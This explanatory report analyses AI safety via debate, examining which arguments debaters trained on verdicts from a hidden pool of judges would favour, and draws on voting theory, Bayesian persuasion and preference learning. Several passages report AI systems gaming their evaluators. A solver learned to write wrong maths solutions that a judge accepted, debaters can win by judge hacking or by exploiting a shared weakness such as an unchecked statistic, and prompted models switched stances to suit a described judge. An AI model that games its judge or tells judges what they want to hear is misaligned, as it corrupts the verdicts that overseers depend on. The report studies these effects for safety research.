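# Training AI debaters against a pool of judges instead of one known judge

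## What is a debater trained to do when it cannot tell who will judge?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and the developer trains both systems to win. The judge may be a person or an AI model weaker than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the procedure at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Most later research is about whether the judge ends up with the right answer. Less research has addressed the narrower question of what sort of argument the training favours when judges differ and a debater cannot find out which one it will face.

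### The debate game

In the original version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads everything and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (one debater's win is the other's loss), so each has reason to attack weaknesses in the other's case. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use a debater's opening answer.

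Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of dispute to its end, and never sees a full list of the merits of Alaska and Bali.

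The scheme rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues tested the claim in a small experiment. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels of it to an image classifier, one program arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Given six pixels chosen at random, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the two programs chose the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, which Irving and colleagues attributed to the rule that only non-blank pixels could be revealed. But the programs also had unlimited access to the classifier and simulated thousands of continuations before each move, so they knew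 their judge about as well as any debater could.

The evidence for the claim is mixed when the judges are people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate raised people's accuracy on science and technology questions from 41.3% to 57.6%. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical devices moved people's verdicts towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

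The claim helps less on questions of value anyway, since the two sides may agree on every fact. Two judges who want different things from a city can hear the same true statements and rule differently without either being mistaken. Irving and colleagues anticipated this problem, remarking that one could easily doubt debate on complex moral questions and still trust it to tell a cat from a dog.

### Running debates and training on verdicts

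The word "debate" covers two different activities. In one, researchers instruct existing models to argue and check whether a judge does better after reading the debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did this with programming problems and visual puzzles, and found that debate helped a weak judge in three of five pairings of models but not in the other two. In this kind of experiment, the verdicts have no effect on the debaters, whose arguments come from their earlier training and the prompt.

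In the other activity, the verdict becomes a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the debater to make winning arguments more likely. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model this way in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The model debated copies of itself about short stories that the judge could see only through the debaters' quotations. Its reward was the judge's confidence in its side. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during training.

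In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a much stronger model on competition mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.) One debater writes a solution, the other argues that it is wrong, and a weaker model judges the exchange by voting eight times. The solver's reward is the fraction *r* of votes it wins, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. When there was no critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding the critic kept the judge able to tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer, although the critic needed a word limit to keep it from judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

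A debater can be trained on verdicts without having any theory of its judge, because training makes winning arguments more likely whatever the reason they won. To predict what a trained debater will do, we therefore need to know whose verdicts supplied the reward and what information the debater had when it argued.

### Fixed, announced and hidden judges

Suppose two debaters argue about whether a city should ban private cars from its centre, one for the ban and one against. Some possible judges value liberty most, some fairness and some tradition. Each of these groups is a judge type, meaning that its members respond to arguments in the same way. The judge pool is the set of all possible judges together with the probability of drawing each one, and the pool composition is the share of each type. Suppose 45% of judges value liberty most, 35% fairness and 20% tradition.

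If the same judge decides every debate and that judge prizes liberty, the debater for the ban learns to talk about the freedom to walk and cycle. It learns nothing about appealing to tradition, because no tradition-minded judge ever scores it. Arnesen and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both trained debaters against a single fixed judge. The mathematics experiment used eight votes, but all eight were samples from one frozen model, so averaging them reduced that model's noise without adding a second point of view.

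With an announced judge, the developer draws a judge from the pool for each debate and tells the debaters who it is. A debater can then learn to match its argument to the judge, for example by appealing to liberty when the judge values liberty and to the old market square when the judge is a traditionalist. It doesn't have to divide its argument between judge types, because the other types won't judge that debate. Against a given opponent, a debater that knows the judge can do at least as well as one that doesn't, because it can ignore that information.

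A hidden judge is also drawn from the pool, but the debaters learn nothing about the draw, so each has to use the same opening whichever judge is drawn. If a passage about the old market square wins over traditionalists but irritates liberty judges, its effect on the debater's reward depends on each type's share of the pool. Over many debates, the debater's average reward is its expected wins, meaning the average of its win rates against each judge type, weighted by that type's share.

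The notation that Irving and colleagues use for short debates makes the difference exact. They write the judge as a function *H*, which takes the question *q* and the statements and returns 1 if the first speaker wins. In a debate with one statement *x* and one reply *y*, the first speaker can be sure of winning if

$$\exists x\, \forall y:\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, if some statement beats every possible reply. There is only one *H*. For a pool, number the judge types *i* and give each its own function $H_i$. A debater with an announced judge can be sure of winning if

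$$\forall i\, \exists x\, \forall y:\; H_i(q,x,y)=1,$$

so a different statement will do for each type. A debater with a hidden judge needs

$$\exists x\, \forall i\, \forall y:\; H_i(q,x,y)=1,$$

one statement that beats every reply before every type. The last condition is far harder to meet. Where no statement meets it, the debater has to accept losing some judges some of the time, and which judges it gives up depends on the numbers.

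A debater has to use one way of arguing for the whole pool only when the judge is hidden, because it then can't adapt its arguments to the judge. It may still argue differently about cars than about vaccines, respond to its opponent, or vary its wording at random.

In practice, training against a fixed judge can resemble training against a hidden one. Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as their judge, after training it further on human verdicts from two earlier debate experiments. Irving and colleagues had likewise proposed training a model to predict human verdicts, since human time is expensive. If such a model sees the transcript but not who judged it, its best prediction is the share of people who would side with each debater. A debater rewarded with that estimate is then maximising its expected wins across those people, even though one frozen model issues every verdict. This is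 an inference from how such predictors learn. The effect probably matters little for the short stories, where the text supports one answer and people disagree mostly by mistake, but it would matter a great deal for the car ban.

### How much the debater knows

From here on, this report assumes that the debater knows the pool but gets no clue about the individual judge, because this case is the simplest to analyse. The debater can "know" the pool without being told what share of it each type of judge makes up, because training on enough of the pool's verdicts will adapt its behaviour to those shares.

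In real debates, a debater can pick up clues about a hidden judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could state their current beliefs, ask questions and make requests during the debate. A judge who asks what will become of the old market reveals a good deal about their concerns, and a capable debater could open in general terms, wait for a question like that and then adapt. The debate would then become more like one in which the judge was announced at the start.

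The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues fits the assumption better. They recorded what each judge believed about the topic beforehand, arranged for roughly half to start from a true general belief and half from a false one, and told the debaters none of this. But both debaters were prompted copies of Claude Opus 4.5 that were not trained on the verdicts. The experiment is therefore evidence about how a mixed audience responds to arguments, but not about which arguments training on its verdicts would favor over thousands of rounds.

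### What models do with a description of the judge

The closest evidence on whether language models adjust to a judge before anyone trains them to comes from an earlier experiment by much the same team. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) uses subjective questions, which have no answer key. The experiment started with 300 questions: 200 moral scenarios from the MoralChoice dataset; 50 dilemmas from MoCa, a collection based on cognitive-science papers; and 50 contested opinion questions from BeRDS, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

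Four models served as debaters: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers asked each model each question five times and took its most frequent answer as its prior stance. They then reworded the question and asked again. If any model changed its answer, they dropped the question, which left 145 questions.

Next, each model had to choose a side to defend. The researchers prompted the model to convince the judge and gave it a description of that judge, which they had written by hand to clash with the model's prior stance. In one case, a model that had put doing one's duty above retribution got a description of a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. In a comparison condition, the models got the same questions and goal but no description of the judge. The researchers ran both conditions for debate and for consultancy, in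 which an adviser argues for one answer without an opponent and the judge asks questions.

When the models were given a description of the judge, they often abandoned their prior stance for the one the judge would presumably prefer. Without a description, they rarely did. McNemar's test, which compares paired answers to the same question under two conditions, gave a p-value below 0.0001 in both debate and consultancy, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the p-value doesn't measure its size. Carro and colleagues show the rates only in a chart, but they call the rate without a description "substantially lower" for all four models. The two OpenAI models switched more often in debate, where they faced an opponent, while Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where they did not.

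So these models, with no debate training, chose what to argue partly by who they had been told was listening, as one would expect of a debater with an announced judge. The models in the comparison condition had no pool to aim at and no verdicts to learn from, so their behavior does not show that a debater facing a hidden judge will fall back on its own views. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts from the 45/35/20 pool could draw on what it had learned from them instead.

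A more basic limit is that the judges in the descriptions did not exist. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model with no persona and instructions to stay objective, judged every debate. The researchers could therefore measure whether models switch sides to suit a judge, but not whether switching helps them win.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their prior stance than when they argued against it, but some of this advantage may have come from the judge sharing that stance. Many of the questions, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have, have an answer that most chat models agree on, and the judge was also a chat model. It picked the same side of a given question in about 85% of repeated debates, regardless of who was arguing. Also, when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without knowing which model held what view, it rated those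 that went against the debater's prior stance as clearer, more relevant and better supported, so poor quality apparently doesn't explain why they lost more often.

### Four things the training might produce

Unlike the models in that experiment, the debaters in the car debate cannot switch sides, so they can adapt only their arguments. When the judge is hidden, the debater in favour of the ban might learn one of four strategies. Under majority targeting, it argues that a street without cars leaves people free to walk, trade and linger as they please, which suits the 45 liberty judges in every 100 and neglects the rest. With a hedged argument, it offers each type of judge a little of what that type wants, or relies on a phrase like "give the centre back to its people", which one judge can take to mean freedom, another equal access and a third the town as it was before cars. A cross-judge argument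 persuades all three types about equally well. Evidence that ambulances would reach patients faster might do this, if it held for the city in question. Finally, the debater may exploit a shared weakness, an error or bias common to most judges in the pool, for instance by quoting a suspiciously exact number of lives saved that liberty judges, fairness judges and traditionalists all fail to check.

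## Which argument wins most often across a pool?

Which of these the debater learns depends on how often each one wins before each type of judge, and on how common those types are. Write $p_i$ for the share of judge type $i$ in the pool, and $w_i(x)$ for the probability that argument $x$ wins before a judge of that type while the opponent keeps arguing in the same way. The expected wins of $x$ are

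$$W(x)=\sum_i p_i\,w_i(x).$$

Training on verdicts pushes the debater towards the argument $x$ with the largest $W(x)$. The pool in effect acts as a single judge who sides with $x$ with probability $W(x)$. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) makes the same reduction for a speaker in an economic model who knows the distribution of possible listeners.

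Averaging over the pool discards information about how an argument's wins are spread across judges. An argument that always wins before 60% of judges and never before the rest earns the same average reward as one that wins 60% of the time before every judge. Judges whose verdict no argument can change don't affect the debater's choice, because they add the same amount to every $W$. Against a fixed opponent, the debater gains nothing by picking between arguments at random, because an average of several values of $W$ can't exceed the largest.

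### A pool of three judge types

Take the car debate again, with liberty judges as type A, fairness judges as type B and traditionalists as type C. The debater for the ban has three arguments available, with these chances of winning against a fixed opponent:

| Argument | Type A | Type B | Type C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority-targeted | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Hedged | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
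| Cross-judge | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

These numbers are invented to show the mechanism. The table has no separate row for arguments that exploit a weakness the judges share, because they also win about equally often before every type of judge, so the reward can't distinguish them from cross-judge arguments.

Weighting each row by the pool composition gives the expected wins. The last column is the score of a debater that knows the judge's type and can use the best argument for it.

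| Pool (A/B/C, %) | Majority-targeted | Hedged | Cross-judge | Judge known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60/30/10 | **0.600** | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.718 |
| 50/35/15 | 0.550 | **0.5875** | 0.580 | 0.697 |
| 40/35/25 | 0.500 | 0.5705 | **0.580** | 0.675 |

The arguments and the judges' reactions to them are the same in every row. Only the shares change, and a different argument wins in each pool.

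The targeted argument needs more than a bare majority of liberty judges to win most often. It scores $0.30+0.50\,p_A$, where $p_A$ is the liberty judges' share of the pool, so it overtakes the cross-judge argument only when that share exceeds 56%. If fairness judges are three times as common as traditionalists, the share must be a little over 59% for it to overtake the hedged argument as well. The choice between the hedged and cross-judge arguments depends mostly on how many traditionalists are in the pool. The hedged argument does 13 points worse than the cross-judge argument with traditionalists, but 4 points better with liberty judges and 2 points better with fairness judges. In the 45/35/20 pool from earlier, the two almost tie, at 0.579 for the hedged argument and 0.580 for the cross-judge argument.

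Training may not produce the argument that wins most often. In the 60/30/10 pool, targeting wins only 3 more debates per 1,000 than hedging. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take about 200,000 debates with each argument, so a real training run could easily settle on either. The formula also ranks only the arguments that the model tries. A model that starts out writing cautious, balanced prose may improve its hedging for a long time without producing a speech addressed only to liberty judges.

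No one seems to have measured this table for trained debaters. In their 2026 study of human and AI judges, Carro and colleagues still described debates with several judges as empirically underexplored. The nearest training experiment, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), used competing messages instead of debates. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, each with a different persona, chose between two messages, and El and Zou trained the model on the message that more people preferred. The model saw the product or candidate it was writing about but not who would read the message, so the audience was a hidden pool.

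On average, the trained models won between 53% and 55% of their comparisons with the untrained ones in each of the three tasks. In a check with human participants, one of the trained models wrote the preferred product description in 520 of 925 comparisons. So training against a hidden pool raises the win rate. But these win rates combine all the personas, so they don't show whether the models' messages appealed to the largest group or to everyone. The training also didn't quite maximise expected wins, because a message preferred by 11 of the 20 personas counted as much as one preferred by all 20.

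### What knowing the judge is worth

In the 60/30/10 pool, a debater that knows the judge can use the targeted argument for type A, the hedged one for type B and the cross-judge one for type C. Its expected wins are $0.6\times0.80+0.3\times0.60+0.1\times0.58=0.718$, compared with 0.600 for the best single argument. The difference is the value of knowing the judge:

$$V=\sum_i p_i\max_x w_i(x)\;-\;\max_x\sum_i p_i\,w_i(x).$$

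Here $V$ is 0.118, or about 12 extra wins in every 100 debates. It is never negative, and it is zero only if one argument is best for every type in the pool. It also measures how much a debater can gain from guessing who is judging. For example, if a judge's question about the old market reveals the judge's type, the debater can use it to win up to 12 more debates in every 100.

*V* assumes that the debater makes perfect use of what it knows, which a real learner may not. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports a comparable measurement from simulated control tasks in which users want different things. In one kitchen task, policies trained on a single reward model for all users succeeded 50.0% of the time. Policies for individual users succeeded every time when the feedback was labelled by annotator, and 90.4% of the time when the training method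 had to infer the differences from anonymous feedback. On a task with a simulated humanoid, the single reward model scored 76.3, the anonymous method 77.9 and the method with labels 88.3, so most of the advantage depended on the labels. Another method, VPL, also had the labels but did about as badly as the single reward model on all five tasks, so the labels helped only when the method could use them effectively.

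### Averaging over judges is a voting rule

When judges disagree, adding up their verdicts settles the disagreement in a particular way, whether or not the developer thinks of it as a vote. Suppose that the opponent picks its argument $y$ at random from a list of $m$, each equally likely, and let $w_i(x,y)$ be the chance that type $i$ sides with $x$ against $y$. Then

$$W(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{y}\Big(\sum_i p_i\,w_i(x,y)\Big).$$

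The bracketed term is the share of the pool that $x$ wins over when it meets $y$, and $W(x)$ is the average of that share over all the opponent's arguments. This is a Borda score, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the voting rule in the 18th century. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival that a voter places lower. Dividing a candidate's points by the number of voters and the number of rivals gives its average vote share against a random rival. The averaging works the same way here, except that an argument for the ban meets only arguments against it, whereas Borda's voters rank all the candidates in a single list.

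A Borda winner can lose to another candidate head to head. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has 21 voters and four candidates. Candidate C beats every other candidate in a two-way vote, and beats B by 11 to 10. But B wins the Borda count by 44 points to C's 38, because all 21 voters prefer B to the weak candidate D, while only 14 prefer C to D.

The same thing can happen in the car debate. Suppose 60% of judges are liberty judges, and the opponent tosses a coin to choose between a speech defending people's choice of how to travel and a speech predicting that shops will lose customers. Suppose also that a speech about freedom beats both before every liberty judge and loses to both before everyone else, so it wins 60% of debates. A speech about ambulance times beats the shops speech before every judge, but beats the travel speech only before the 40% who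 are not liberty judges. It wins 100% of debates against the shops speech and 40% against the travel speech, which averages 70%. The debater therefore learns to talk about ambulances, even though the freedom speech would win every debate before the liberty judges, who are the majority.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. It also reports the classic complaint that bland options beat distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. This is only a tendency, since the most divisive argument had the highest average in the 60/30/10 pool above.

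The result depends on what the opponent says. If the opponent has three wordings of the travel speech and one of the shops speech, and picks among the four at random, the ambulance speech drops to 55% and the freedom speech wins again with 60%, even though no judge has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models make this problem worse because they produce many near-copies of the same answer, and the number of copies is weak evidence of what people want. If the opponent chose replies deliberately, the calculation would change again, because a uniform average would no longer describe what the debater faces.

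### Hidden context in preference learning

Borda scores also come up when a developer trains on a model of human preferences instead of on live verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual procedure, people compare pairs of responses. The developer fits a reward model that gives each response a single score, then trains the AI system to produce high-scoring responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes what happens in this procedure when people disagree. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's comparisons but isn't an input to the reward model, which includes the type of a hidden judge.

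Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry assumption that response $a$ beats response $b$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}},$$

where $u$ is the score. When people differ in their preferences, there may be no scores that fit all the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a free choice of score for every response, the best-fitting scores put the responses in the order of their Borda scores.

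Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each response equals the response's actual average. The predicted average rises with the response's score, so a response with a higher actual average must have a higher score.

The theorem describes an ideal case. In a real reward model, the scores can't all be set freely because one network produces them all. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that a reward model restricted in this way can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator prefers the same one.

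Even in the ideal case, the scores don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit each because the information is a slight nuisance, while the other 20% gain 10 units each. Showing the information benefits users by 1.2 units on average but loses 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This happens because a response's Borda score is its average percentile across people's rankings, and a percentile doesn't depend on how much is at stake for the person doing the ranking.

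Debate wins have the same limitation. Arnesen and colleagues rewarded debaters based on the judge's confidence, which is more detailed than a verdict alone, but a judge can be very confident about something they hardly care about.

More comparisons would not fix this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. Comparisons do give the right order if the hidden differences act like noise with the same distribution for every response, but the Pell Grant example does not meet that condition. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) suggests working around this problem by learning a separate reward for each type of user and then averaging the rewards. For a judge pool, this would require the developer to know the judges' types during training, even if the debater never learns them.

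Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of averaging on a dataset where one group of comparisons rewards helpful answers and another rewards harmless ones. They trained a reward model on each half and a third on both together, then tested whether each model preferred a safe answer or one that a "jailbreak" prompt had tricked a chatbot into giving. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the jailbroken answer in 52.4% of cases and the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%. The combined model, which gives a single score for a divided pool, fell between them at 25.1%. On ordinary questions, it agreed with people's judgements of helpfulness 68.2% of the time, close to the 72.6% of the model trained on helpfulness alone.

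Changing how the reward model is fitted changes the voting rule. *Differential Voting* (2026) proposes training losses that imitate the Copeland and Kemeny rules. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers switch rules without mentioning it when they replace people's individual choices with the majority's before fitting the reward model. This produces Copeland's rule, which counts how many majority contests each option wins. Under that rule, the freedom speech would beat the ambulance speech because a majority prefers it to each of the opponent's two speeches.

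How much of this applies to debate depends on what the judge model reads. If it reads the whole exchange, as Arnesen and colleagues' did, the debater's reward depends on the opponent it actually faces. A reward model that scores single speeches ranks them by how they did against the speeches in its training data. If opponents have since changed their approach, the debater keeps optimising against opponents it no longer faces.

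### Persuading a receiver of unknown type

Economists have studied a related problem with one speaker and a perfectly rational listener. In Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, a sender wants a receiver to take some action and commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal about the facts. The receiver knows the rule, updates their beliefs correctly on what they hear, and takes the action if it is in their own interest. A standard example is a prosecutor who designs an investigation to get a conviction from a judge.

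*Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) added a receiver whose type the sender doesn't know. By acting, the receiver gains $\omega$ and loses $r$, both between 0 and 1. The receiver knows $r$ privately but can learn about $\omega$ only from the sender's disclosures, and acts if the expected gain exceeds the loss. The sender could reveal the same information to everyone, or ask the receiver for $r$ and tailor the information to the answer. Kolotilin and colleagues proved that asking doesn't help the sender, because one public disclosure rule can achieve anything a tailored one can.

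The proof uses the receiver's expected payoff as a function of their type. Because receivers can lie about their type or ignore what they hear, this function must be convex and fall between the payoff from no information and the payoff from full information. Its slope determines how often each type acts. Kolotilin and colleagues showed that each function that meets these conditions comes from some public rule, so a menu of tailored rules adds nothing new.

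Knowing the receiver's type can still help the sender. Suppose the benefit $\omega$ and the cost $r$ are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the sender cares only about whether the receiver acts. If the sender knows that the cost is 0.8, it can announce only whether the benefit is above 0.6. That is true 40% of the time, and the average benefit is then 0.8, just enough to persuade the receiver. Receivers with a cost below 0.5 act without hearing anything. Averaged over all types, the receiver acts 75% of the time.

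When the receiver's type is hidden, a message that raises the expected benefit to $m$ persuades a fraction $m$ of receivers. A rational receiver's expectations must average out to the original 0.5 across all the messages the sender might send, so exactly 50% of receivers act, whatever the sender reveals. Knowing the receiver is therefore worth 0.25. Asking receivers for their cost can't recover any of this, because they have a reason to lie. A receiver with a cost of 0.8 who answers honestly gets information that leaves them no better off on average, but if they claimed a cost of 0.9, they would get a more selective announcement and be better off.

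The working paper behind the article, by Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016), also describes the best public rule for many common distributions of type, including the normal distribution. The sender reveals the exact benefit when it is below a threshold, and otherwise says only that it is above the threshold. This works because grouping moderate benefits with large ones persuades some receivers whom a moderate benefit alone would not. As receivers become more reluctant, the sender has to reveal more.

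Several of the assumptions fail for debate. The most important one is that receivers differ only in how reluctant they are, so anything that persuades a receiver with a cost of 0.8 also persuades one with a cost of 0.3. Judges of the car ban also differ in which arguments persuade them. The passage about the old market wins over traditionalists but puts off liberty judges, and neither group is simply harder to persuade than the other.

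The result about asking can also fail if the receiver has three or more possible actions, or if payoffs are not linear in the state. In a supplement to their article, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) showed that tailored information can beat public information in these cases. A judge who reports a degree of confidence, instead of only naming a winner, has many possible actions rather than two.

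Debaters also don't commit to a disclosure rule before they learn the facts, and the judge hears from an opponent too. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) gives the receiver a second source of information that the sender can't see, and shows that the sender can learn to allow for it from the receiver's actions alone. But that source behaves the same way in every round, whereas an opponent can answer what the debater has just said. Finally, the model assumes rational receivers, who can't be wrong on average. This assumption excludes judge hacking and shared weaknesses, so we can't use the model to estimate how much a debater would gain from them.

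The model gives some support to the assumption that a debater learns its pool through training. *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2023) studies a sender who faces a long series of receivers without knowing the next one's type. Even if an adversary picks the types, the sender's total shortfall over $T$ rounds, compared with the best single rule in hindsight, grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

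A debater that had never trained on the pool's verdicts would resemble the sender studied by Babichenko and colleagues, who doesn't know how common each type of receiver is and tries to keep its *regret* small. Regret is the largest gap, across all receiver types, between what the sender gets and what it could have got by knowing the receiver's type. If the sender knows which facts the receiver would welcome more, it can keep its regret to at most $1/e$, about 0.37. If it knows nothing about the receiver's preferences, it has no useful guarantee once there are many possible states of the world.

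In the three-type example, the largest regret is 0.30 for the targeted argument (before fairness judges), 0.22 for the cross-judge argument and 0.18 for the hedged one (both before liberty judges). A debater that minimised its largest regret would therefore hedge in all three pools. Training on verdicts gives it no such reason to hedge, because its average reward depends on each judge type's share of the pool, and in the 60/30/10 pool those shares favour targeting the majority.

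## When does it pay to argue for the largest group of judges?

The case for arguing to the largest group of judges is strongest when any speech that wins over one group loses all the others. Suppose 60% of judges value liberty and 40% value fairness, and the debater for the car ban has time to talk about freedom or equal access but not both. If the freedom speech wins over only the liberty group and the equal access speech wins over only the fairness group, the debater wins 60% of debates with the first and 40% with the second, and so never has a reason to mention equal access.

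Training usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the model's original behaviour, which softens this result a little. As Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, the best policy under such a penalty uses argument $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(x)$ is how often the original model used $x$, $r(x)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the debater starts out using both speeches equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, it ends up giving the freedom speech 88% of the time.

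Reinforcement learning from human feedback can favor the majority even more strongly. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to a 60/40 split gives the two options scores that differ by $\log(0.6/0.4)$. The trained model's odds of choosing the popular option are $1.5^{1/\beta}$, so with $\beta=0.1$ it chooses that option 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes this as raising the population's preferences to the 10th or 100th power. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the same split to illustrate the harm to a minority. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the model learns to be direct with everyone.

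In both examples, the options exclude each other and each person's choice is fixed. In a debate, however, most arguments only change the probability of a verdict, and a debater can revise one paragraph while keeping the rest. The size of a group of judges therefore matters less than the number of its verdicts the revision would change.

### Persuadable judges

Suppose that judges of type $i$ lean towards the debater by an amount $s_i$ after hearing both sides, and that the chance of winning such a judge follows the logistic curve

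$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_i}}.$$

The curve is steepest at a win rate of 50% and nearly flat close to 0 and 100%. Its slope is $w_i(1-w_i)$, so a small improvement with type $i$ raises the debater's expected wins in proportion to

$$p_i\,w_i(1-w_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the type's share of the pool. Here is what that means for a debater that already does very well with the majority:

| Judge type | Share of pool | Current win rate | Value of a small improvement |
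| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberty | 60% | 0.95 | 0.0285 |
| Fairness | 30% | 0.50 | 0.0750 |
| Tradition | 10% | 0.10 | 0.0090 |

A small improvement with fairness judges wins the debater about 2.6 times as many extra debates as an equal improvement with liberty judges, even though there are half as many fairness judges. The debater already wins 19 out of 20 debates before liberty judges, so it has little to gain there. Raising the fairness judges' leaning by 0.5 would win it about 37 more debates per 1,000, while the same increase with liberty judges would win it about 11 more.

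If the debater starts with even odds before every group of judges, the three values are 0.15, 0.075 and 0.025, so it gains most by targeting the majority, the liberty judges. They remain the best target until the debater wins about 85% of debates before them. After that, it gains more from fairness judges, provided its win rate with them is still near 50%. It also gains more from undecided fairness judges if it wins fewer than 15% of debates before the majority, perhaps because it is defending something most judges dislike. The debater may therefore target the majority during only part of its training.

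This doesn't mean that the debater will give up its majority to please a smaller group. Suppose a passage about residents who can't afford a car offends liberty judges, lowering their leaning by two units for every unit it adds among fairness judges. Starting from the win rates in the table, including a little of this passage raises the overall win rate. But as liberty judges become less certain, each further addition loses more of their votes. The debater should stop when its win rate has fallen from 95% to about 93% with liberty judges and risen from 50% to about 54% with fairness judges. This adds only 1 or 2 wins per 1,000 debates.

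The opponent has the same reason to concentrate on fairness judges. Its win rate with each type is $1-w_i$, so $w_i(1-w_i)$ is the same for both debaters. They therefore compete for the same judges, even though they argue for opposite answers and one is far ahead with the majority.

But a debater can win 50% of its debates even if none of the judges is persuadable. Half of the fairness judges might own cars and always oppose the ban, while the other half always support it. No small change to the debater's speech would then change any verdict. These judges would be two types, and the table should list them separately. To find the persuadable judges, a developer would need to show the same judges several versions of a speech and count how many verdicts change.

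### How the training algorithm weights judges

The factor $w(1-w)$ also appears in research on training models with win-or-lose rewards. Bae and colleagues studied mathematics problems that a model solves with probability $p$. They proved that the distance between the original policy and the best one, measured by reverse KL divergence, is at least $p(1-p)/2\beta^2$. This bound is largest when the model succeeds on half its attempts. If the model always succeeds or always fails, the distance is zero, so it has nothing to learn from the problem.

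Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on software engineering and mathematics in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*. When a model mostly failed at a task, they restarted it partway through one of its successful attempts, and when it mostly succeeded, partway through a failed one. This moved success rates towards 50%. On a software benchmark, a 14-billion-parameter model reached the ordinary method's best score in about half the time. Neither experiment involved judges with different values, so applying the results to a judge pool is an inference.

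*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) is more relevant to judging because it compares reward models. It found that training raised the reward faster when the reward varied more across a model's answers. A more accurate reward model could even give worse results from the same amount of training if its scores varied too little. So a debater will learn slowly from judges in the pool who give nearly every speech the same verdict, even if their reasons are sound.

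Some training algorithms partly correct for this. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common one, has the model write several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For win-or-lose rewards, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{w(1-w)}$, so the division changes the weight from $w(1-w)$ to $\sqrt{w(1-w)}$. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) reports the same result for reasoning problems.

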